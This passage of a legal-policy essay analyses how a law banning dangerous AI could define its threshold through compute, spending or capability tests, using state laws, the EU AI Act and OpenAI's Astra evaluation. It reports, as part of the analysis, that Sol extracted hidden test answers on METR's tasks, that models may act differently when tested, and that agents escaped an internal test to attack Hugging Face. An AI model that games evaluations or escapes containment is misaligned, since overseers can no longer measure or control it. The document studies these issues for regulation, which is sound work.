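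Falling below the compute threshold does not prove that a model is safe. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the Act also allows regulators to identify highly capable models by other means, including benchmarks. The Commission can therefore classify a model as highly capable even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

A criminal ban could not simply copy the presumption, because American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime. In 1979 the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because jurors might have thought they had to presume that the defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. A legislature could achieve a similar effect by making it an offence to exceed the compute threshold and allowing the developer to prove, as a defence, that the model was harmless. The developer would then lose if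 the evidence did not settle the question.

The American state laws have no such procedure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* define a "frontier model" in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Ball and Ramakrishnan had worried that states would measure compute differently, so that a model might be covered in one state but not in its neighbour. So far the states have mostly avoided this by copying each other's definitions.

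California and New York cover a developer that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold, so the developer's duties can begin before training reaches the threshold. The Illinois definition omits "intends to use" and covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model, which makes it less clear whether a developer is covered when a training run has just begun.

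The duties are fairly light. Illinois goes furthest by requiring outside audits of large AI developers, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in the United States. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), these developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

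The software distributor Carahsoft puts the penalties in Illinois at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. In California, the civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and fails to publish its report breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

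New York's law comes closest to a prohibition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the state does not assess the model before accepting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter and would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026. The amended text does not include the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the changes also cut the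 maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

Congress could override these laws, but the president can't do so alone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the Act soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Such an order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court or agencies to withhold some grants, but it does not repeal a state's statute. Illinois still enacted its law about seven months later. California's Act expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

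### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds partly on the basis of cost. They estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. A threshold at that level exempts universities and most start-ups and applies to companies that can afford a compliance department.

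Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much weaker in general. But if it cuts compute to stay under the threshold and keeps the same methods, it gets a worse model. Large training runs also need so many chips that the cloud company renting them out is likely to notice.

The link between compute and danger has three steps, and Heim and Koessler accept that none of them is perfect. More compute reliably lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training material. A lower loss usually brings better performance on tasks, though some abilities improve suddenly and a few get worse for a while. More capable models are usually riskier, but the risk also depends on who uses them and how well prepared everyone else is.

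They therefore recommend lighter and more provisional duties when the measure of risk is cruder. They also think the threshold should be higher when the duties it triggers are stricter. They note that regulators in other fields also use simple measurements to decide what to examine more closely. In American ecological risk assessments, for example, a high enough concentration of a contaminant leads to a more thorough assessment. A permanent ban enforced by prison is about as strict and final as law gets, so by their reasoning it would need either a much better measure of risk or a threshold so high that hardly anything harmless could reach it.

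They also write that tort and criminal law should "of course not hinge on compute thresholds". They were discussing laws that apply after harm, so the remark leaves open whether a legislature could punish a training run before any harm occurs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests, however, that courts could treat compute as a sign of how much risk a system poses even where no statute sets a threshold. In a negligence case, for example, a judge might expect more testing from a company that had just completed a very large training run.

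The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. When she wrote, no model in public use had crossed the American threshold, so that threshold could only have been a guess about future models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say much the same of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters saw its 10²⁶ threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

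An arbitrary threshold is not necessarily a bad one, since speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary. But the danger from a model trained with 10²⁶ operations changes much more over time than the danger of driving at 56 mph.

### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose these improvements make training three times as efficient every year, which is roughly what past estimates for language models suggest. An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations when the law passes then needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3 after one year and 10²⁶ ÷ 9 after two:

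| Years after the law passes | Compute needed for what once took 10²⁶ | What a run just under 10²⁶ can now match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | An original run of 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | An original run of 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | An original run of 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | An original run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the compute needed for the same ability is still just above the EU's threshold, but it soon falls below that too. The pace of efficiency gains is uncertain, but a slower pace would only delay the drop. If efficiency doubled each year instead, the compute needed would take a little over three years to fall tenfold.

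The problem is manageable for existing laws because the leading companies have also been using more compute each year, so their models will mostly stay above the threshold. The models that fall below it come from followers, which match last year's abilities with less compute. Under a ban, the leaders would also have to stay within the threshold, which would give them a strong reason to assign their best researchers to efficiency. The strongest legal model would then improve threefold a year by the measure in the table. To hold abilities steady, a legislature would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

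Hooker's evidence that small models are catching up includes Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily beats Falcon 180B, an earlier open model from Abu Dhabi with more than twenty times as many parameters. But comparing parameters greatly exaggerates the gap in compute. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, because the model with less compute won. Both models were also well below 10²⁵ operations, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models that the laws cover.

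A company can also save compute by distillation, training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Fenwick describes how a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher and still stay below the EU's compute threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 dealt with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended Act leaves that clause out.

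Distillation is a smaller loophole in a ban than in a reporting law, because training the teacher model would also be illegal. Distillation would still help a developer that had a powerful model from before the ban, or could use one from a country without a ban.

Compute used after training is probably the most awkward problem for these laws. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better on many problems when it has longer to think, so its abilities depend partly on how much compute its user can afford. Its training compute is the same however long it thinks. OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. They think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full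 o1 in both subjects.

A new flagship model does not always use more training compute than the last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute then produced larger gains. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. The model trained with the most compute is therefore not always the most capable, though GPT-5 may be a temporary exception to the trend of rising compute.

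*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the main training run. Fine-tuning a model to do something dangerous therefore barely changes its total training compute, even if the law counts every operation.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations keeps getting cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. There may be fewer companies than models, since one company can release several, but the regulators' work would still grow quickly, and many of the models would be well behind the leaders by then.

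A regulator could lower the compute threshold to cover efficient models that now fall below it, or raise it to exempt ordinary models that now exceed it, but no single threshold would correct both errors. For this reason, Heim and Koessler say that the right direction is not obvious, even for a regulator with the power to update the threshold.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile threshold is a sensible way to decide whom to inspect, because the number of inspectors is limited. It would be a strange basis for a ban, because it would always prohibit the top-ranked models, even if they were harmless. A developer also could not know whether its training run was legal until it had seen what everyone else released that year.

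### Developers B and D at the line

Suppose Developer B trains its weather model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A threshold based only on compute, set at 10²⁶ operations, would cover the model. SB 1047 would also have covered it if the compute cost more than $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*, the bill applied to any "artificial intelligence model" that exceeded both thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the RAISE Act originally used the same two thresholds. Under either bill, B's model would have been exempt only if its compute had cost $100 million or less, but that cost has no bearing on whether a weather model is dangerous.

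Current state laws do not apply to B because they cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. B's model does little besides forecast the weather. The EU's extra duties also apply only to general-purpose models, so B would not need to rebut the presumption.

This solves B's problem but makes the rule less certain. Nobody can measure generality in operations, and "designed for" makes the test depend again on what the developer was trying to make. The weather model is easy to classify, but a model trained on the whole scientific literature to predict chemical reactions might not be. Under a ban, its developer would want to know whether the model was legal before spending $100 million.

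Developer D wants to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so it divides the work into four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵, each starting from the model that the previous run produced. A threshold between those two figures misses D if it applies to each run separately. D loses almost no capability, because the finished model has had all the training. Heim and Koessler's point that avoiding the threshold means accepting a weaker model is true of a company that uses less compute, but not of D, which uses the full amount.

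California's definition prevents this version by adding the compute used for the original run to that used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. D's total is therefore 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations also created a new covered model.

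One better option for D would be to hand the second half of the training to another company. California combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person" has used and does not mention affiliates. A court might well treat the arrangement as evasion, but D could argue that the other company's compute does not count toward its own total.

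Alternatively, D could train four separate specialist models, each below the 10²⁶ threshold, and have them work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens of small models running in parallel are necessarily safer than one large one. Counting all the compute a company uses for training would catch this, but it would also catch a company with forty harmless small products. A legislature could instead forbid splitting a training run to avoid the threshold, but then the case would again depend partly on D's purpose.

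### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose identifying the companies at the frontier of AI instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Regulators would supervise everything done by a company that spent more than a set amount on AI research, including how it trained and tested models, guarded its secrets and screened its staff. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change constantly and a sound product can become risky overnight if the firm selling it gets into trouble. Medicines, by contrast, change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time.

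Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The research counts if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical human's. A covered company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it found in its models, and would disclose big decisions between reports. Nobody would need to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one.

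The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, sets the threshold at $1 billion in spending over the previous 36 months, including spending by affiliates. This is much lower, averaging about $333 million a year. It also excludes planned spending. A company that newly exceeds the threshold must publish its safety framework within 120 days of the spending first appearing in its audited accounts. A well-funded laboratory could finish a very large training run before then. That delay is tolerable for a duty to publish documents, but a ban that took effect after the audit would come too late.

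A spending threshold handles Developer D better than a compute threshold because the spending on D's four runs and four specialists all appears in the same company's accounts. If D moved some of that spending to subsidiaries, courts could apply the tests they already use for companies that split up to avoid banking or labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few firms are at the frontier that a sham would be easy to spot. The tests would work less well on independent companies that agreed to share a project.

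Developer B also avoids supervision, but only because its research doesn't have the aim the clause specifies. If the clause counted all spending on AI, a sufficiently expensive weather model would bring B under supervision. The clause combines a precise dollar figure with a purpose test, and the word "foreseeable" loosens that test so that a company can't avoid supervision by denying an obvious aim. Developer A talks about superintelligence but spends little, so it meets the purpose test but not the spending threshold.

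A spending threshold also becomes outdated, and as a measure of what a company can build, it does so faster than a compute threshold. If training becomes three times as efficient each year and the price of computing halves about every two years, a dollar spent on training buys roughly four times as much ability each year. After two years, a company could match $1 billion of today's training for less than $60 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that they use spending to find the leading companies, not to measure abilities, and that the leaders will keep spending heavily. This is a good answer as long as the danger comes from the leaders. They concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good solution for that.

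Accounting disputes would also replace some disputes about computing operations. Ball's draft counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so a company might argue that half its engineers work mainly on products. But auditors and tax inspectors have settled similar questions for decades, while no comparable profession counts computing operations.

The state laws define their stricter tier by revenue, which is a worse measure than spending. Safe Superintelligence, which plans a single product, could raise billions of dollars and train a model far above 10²⁶ operations before it sold anything. It would then be a frontier developer but not a "large" one. In California it would not need a safety framework, and it would have to publish a report only when it released the model. Legislators seem to have picked revenue largely because it shows which companies can afford lawyers.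 They raised the revenue threshold while the legislature was considering SB 53, one of several changes that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says were meant to answer opponents' concerns. The final Act acknowledges that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

Spending and revenue would be of little use as the test for a ban. A ban has to specify what companies may not build, and knowing that a company spent $1 billion last year does not help with that. These measures are more useful to a supervisor, who can sensibly start with the biggest companies, ask what they are doing and decide how to respond.

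## Capability thresholds

A law banning dangerous AI could name the dangerous ability instead of using compute as a proxy for it. But a court can't apply a phrase like "can attack a power grid" unless the law also defines how much a model must contribute and how reliably it must succeed. Many chatbots could help an attacker a little, and no model would succeed every time.

### Turning an ability into a test

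A vague ban might read: "No one may keep or release an AI model that can attack a power grid." This wording doesn't specify how much human help the model can have or how often it must succeed. Suppose a model explains grid control software to a criminal, who then carries out an attack with ten skilled accomplices. The prosecutor would say that the model can attack a grid, and the defence would say that the people did it. It would also be unclear whether the ban covers a model that works alone but succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

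A precise version would have to settle at least six points. The figures here are invented.

| Point to settle | Precise version | The problem if the law leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cut the power in a replica of a grid's control network, starting from an ordinary internet connection | Lawyers argue about whether giving advice is attacking |
| Success rate | At least 10 of 20 replicas, with one attempt at each | A single lucky success might be enough |
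| Tools and effort | Standard hacking software, 24 hours and $5,000 of computing per attempt, no human help | One side's expert gives the model a month, the other's gives it an hour |
| Version of the model | A copy without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests | The model scores zero because it declines to try |
| Tester | A government institute that keeps the replicas secret | The developer picks a lenient tester, or trains the model on the test |
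| Moment | After each tenth of the planned training compute, and again before release | Nobody tests until the model is finished |

Whether a model meets a capability threshold can depend on how many attempts it is allowed. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four (1 − 0.8⁴), and an 89 per cent chance in ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the model ten long hacking exercises. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. If the law set the threshold at 80 per cent, Astra would meet it when measured by the share of exercises solved at least once, but fall well short when measured by average success rate.

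Chance also affects the result of a test with only 20 replicas. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent against such networks would still defeat at least ten of the 20 about two times in five. A developer that could choose the most favourable result from several rounds of testing could therefore easily stay legal. Adding replicas would make the result more reliable, but would also take more work.

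The precise version gives developers much better notice of what the law forbids. They can run a similar test themselves, and a trial would mostly concern whether the institute followed its procedure. But the precise version does not cover a model that needs 30 hours instead of 24, or one that attacks water systems. A judge could apply the vague version to at least the slower model. The precise version would also become stricter each year without an amendment, because $5,000 buys more computing as prices fall. Keeping the replicas secret prevents cheating but weakens fair notice, which the institute could partly address by publishing a few practice networks.

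### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a fairly vague capability threshold, defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires these capabilities to be judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but it doesn't name a task or a passing score, and the only number it gives is the compute threshold.

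The definition is relative, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. A model that equalled the best of 2024 would no longer meet the standard in 2026, although it could help an attacker as much as before. A relative definition suits the EU, which mainly wants to supervise whichever models are most capable, but in a ban it would have the same flaw as Hooker's percentile threshold.

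The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
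- how many businesses and other users it has, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The annex does not weight these criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment". Two identical models could therefore be classified differently because one has more customers. Counting customers is sensible when officials decide whom to supervise, since a fault in a popular model affects more people, but a model's popularity would be a poor reason to convict someone of building it.

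Developers get some guidance from the European Commission's decisions, because Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it to publish a list of the models it classifies this way. A provider can also challenge a designation in the EU's General Court. The judges would check the procedure, the reasons and whether the Commission had made an obvious error, but they usually give it considerable discretion on complex technical questions.

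### How OpenAI classified Astra

The largest developers also set capability thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and safeguards during development as well for one that reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

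- Without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning systems with extra protection against attack.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique of this policy, described the High level for cybersecurity as vague and the Critical level as seeming "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

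OpenAI made this decision itself, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it was the company's first of this kind. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The finding draws on test scores and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

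The best evidence came from tests by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 AI subagents working under it. The experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

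Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

If the Critical definition were a criminal statute, Astra's lawyers would argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many", and would cite Irregular's results. The prosecutor would answer that the official release of a major browser is about as hardened as ordinary software gets. The two sets of results may not conflict, since Irregular tested without public internet access and might mean something stricter by "fully hardened". OpenAI's finding looks sensible as a precaution, but a jury could easily have a reasonable doubt about it.

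OpenAI resolves doubt in the opposite direction from a criminal court. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. It also treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, though it accepts that laboratory studies might change this. If a legislature copied OpenAI's definitions into a criminal ban, courts would therefore probably find that fewer models crossed the threshold than OpenAI does.

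No court can currently overturn the finding on Astra, because the Critical level is a category in a company's policy and has no legal status. California's SB 53 may provide a limited basis for a challenge, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI uses the 2025 framework to comply, the state could cite the company's promise in it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra in August. A judge would have to decide whether the model has reached a level that OpenAI "cannot rule out", and whether the new controls were adequate. It would be much harder to show that a "holistic judgment" breached the framework.

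A legislature also could not safely adopt whatever capability levels developers publish, because developers can change them. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. If a criminal statute had simply referred to the framework, that edit would have changed the law.

### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how few moves the player needs. A language model can't play directly, so testers connect it through a harness, a program that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

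The foundation that runs the test used two harnesses for Astra. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
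|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law set the threshold at 50 per cent, Astra would exceed it at three of the six effort settings in the Standard harness and at all six in the other harness. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no extra reasoning than with a little, so more effort does not always help.

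ARC Prize considers both harnesses valid for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. A law against dangerous abilities should probably use the most effective harness available, because an attacker would. The law would then have to deal with improvements in harnesses, which can suddenly raise a model's score without further training, so a model that passed the test could later become illegal without having changed.

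Developers' preferences about test harnesses would also change. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for preserving reasoning and compressing conversations, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly without them. If a high score could lead to prosecution, OpenAI would have good reason to defend the Standard harness. Journalists have already mixed up results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for Sol, used a different harness for each model, and that TNW had printed it too.

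The trouble with Sol was how to count cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. In some of METR's software tasks, Sol extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR (2026) got three very different estimates depending on how it treated these attempts:

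| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and more than 3,000 once they put on boots. If a statute set the threshold at 24 hours, Sol would be under it by METR's usual method and over it by the other two. The confidence intervals for the first two estimates also include 24 hours, so neither would be strong evidence in court.

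How cheating should count depends on the purpose of the law. A model that steals an answer has failed a test of whether it can do long engineering projects, but if the legislature is worried about hacking, a model that breaks into its own test has shown the relevant ability. The precise power-grid test would need a rule for a model that turned off the replica's power by attacking the simulator.

Refusals cause a similar problem in biology. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical difficulties in making biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true score is presumably between these two figures, so it could be above or below the threshold.

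Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

Without a usable time horizon for Sol, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This seems a sensible way to deal with a bad measurement. But a developer can't know before training what experts will conclude about its model, so a law based on such judgments would lose much of the certainty that a numerical threshold is supposed to provide.

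METR's independence was also limited, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve what it published about the evaluation. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A statutory tester would need the right to see the model and to publish its findings even if the developer objected.

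### Finding the ability after building it

A developer can only confirm an ability by testing a model that already has it. Training compute is easier to forecast, so the EU can require a provider to give notice before training is complete if, as Freshfields explains, the provider can reasonably foresee that the model will meet the compute threshold. Companies cannot predict as reliably when a model will learn to break into a browser.

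OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August, while the model was still in development. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. A law against *creating* a model with Critical abilities would have applied too late to prevent this one, although it could have required OpenAI to stop training, block access to the model or delete it.

Testing a model's capabilities just before release can be too late, because the model can be dangerous before then. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test inside OpenAI, and one of the two models involved was only for internal use. A thief could also copy a model before anyone had tested it. The problem is worst for superintelligence, since a ban that relied on capability tests alone would require someone to build the system and then test it safely.

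The usual reply is to draw the line earlier, at an ability that normally appears before the dangerous one. The LessWrong essay that compared AGI bans with plutonium limits proposed such a line, and OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, work similarly. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls the second Critical test a "lagging indicator". A regulator could confirm it only after months of extremely rapid progress, so a legislature that wanted to prevent that progress would have to act at High or below.

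A ban set at a lower threshold can block useful models, though. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and in September it classified Astra as Critical. The lower threshold therefore gave about seven months' warning. But a ban at the High level would have covered models that people have used since February to write and repair software, including defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do.

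The seven-month interval is also only a single observation. The gap in capability between Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and Astra was large. In an internal test of software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain and process its models' work, Sol broke 1 of 22 targets and Astra broke 10. A regulator who had seen only Sol's result might have thought there was plenty of time left. No one has observed the full sequence of abilities leading to superintelligence, so no one knows which abilities reliably come first.

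Capability tests also become outdated. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to detect High ability in cybersecurity because recent models score too well on them. Astra scored 100 per cent on a replacement, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Part of that score may have come from memory, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. If a statute named the original test, the legislature would have to amend the statute to replace it.

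### Developer C takes the test

Suppose Developer C is training its assistant under the precise power-grid law. The institute tests a copy after each tenth of the training run. The fifth copy defeats 4 of the 20 replica networks, the sixth defeats 9 and the seventh defeats 13.

C has done nothing illegal up to the sixth test, but after the seventh it possesses a forbidden model that it never wanted and could not have identified sooner. The statute should therefore give C a few days to stop training and delete the copy, and make it an offence only if C fails to do so. The tests would also make C's knowledge easy to prove, because the institute would have sent it the result in writing. C couldn't stay ignorant by skipping a test, because it doesn't set the timetable.

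But C could go back to the sixth copy and sell it. That model cuts the power in almost half of the replicas, yet it is legal because it defeated nine rather than ten. If a customer gave it a week per network instead of 24 hours, or connected it to a better harness, it might well defeat twelve. C could also train the assistant to be bad at attacking power grids and leave its other hacking skills alone. The institute would notice those skills only if it tested for them.

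Lowering the limit to 4 of 20 would stop C at the fifth copy and leave a wider margin for better tools. It would also put more harmless assistants at risk of reaching the limit by chance. A model that can really defeat only 10 per cent of such networks would reach 4 of 20 about 13 per cent of the time. C would also have to take the test at least ten times before it could sell anything.

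## Precision in the statute or judgment in court

Before the precise power-grid law can apply to anyone, officials have to build the replica networks, agree on a success rate and hire testers. The vague version is quick to write, but a court then has to do much of the same work at trial.

### Paying now or paying later

As Kaplow points out, a rule usually costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply. The government pays to write the law once, while developers and courts pay each time they apply it, so a rule is worth its higher drafting cost if they apply it often enough.

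Suppose a rule about dangerous training runs costs $10 million to write and $10,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $200,000 each time (all these figures are invented). The totals are equal after *n* uses, where:

10,000,000 + 10,000*n* = 1,000,000 + 200,000*n*

This gives *n* = 9,000,000 ÷ 190,000, or about 47.

| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
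|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.1 million | $3 million |
| 47 | $10.47 million | $10.4 million |
| 48 | $10.48 million | $10.6 million |
| 200 | $12 million | $41 million |

A speed limit passes 47 uses almost immediately, because every driver who reads the sign is using it. But very few companies train frontier models. If ten of them each planned one run a year close to the legal threshold, they would take nearly five years to reach 47 uses. By then the rule would probably be out of date, and the legislature would have to draft another.

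This is an argument for a standard, but it is weaker than it looks, because asking a lawyer also counts as a use. If each of the ten companies wanted advice on five possible designs a year, together they would pass 47 uses within the first year.

Precedents make the standard cheaper to apply. Suppose the first ten uses produce court judgments that settle the hardest questions, and each later use costs $50,000 instead of $200,000. The break-even point then rises from about 47 uses to about 188. If the first ten uses produced only legal advice, later uses would not become cheaper in this way, because legal advice is confidential and binds nobody.

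The size of the possible harm matters much more than any of these costs. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out more cheaply what it requires. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a clear rule reduced its probability by one in ten thousand because developers knew where to stop. The rule would be worth $100 million on average, about eleven times the extra cost of writing it. Fraud law improved through trial and error, but that process can't replace a clear rule if the first accident might leave no chance to correct the law.

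The same calculation counts against a rule that sets its threshold too high. Settling the law early is useful only if lawmakers know enough or leave a wide margin for error. A wide margin could also do harm, for example by delaying a model that would have found a useful drug. Unlike a catastrophe, though, a strict rule can be reversed later by the legislature.

Kaplow also assumes in his model that information about the costs of caution is public. AI developers know far more than the government about what a delay or an extra test would cost them. A standard such as "reasonable precautions" gives them a reason to exaggerate those costs, while they have less to gain from exaggerating once a fixed rule is in force.

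### Fair notice

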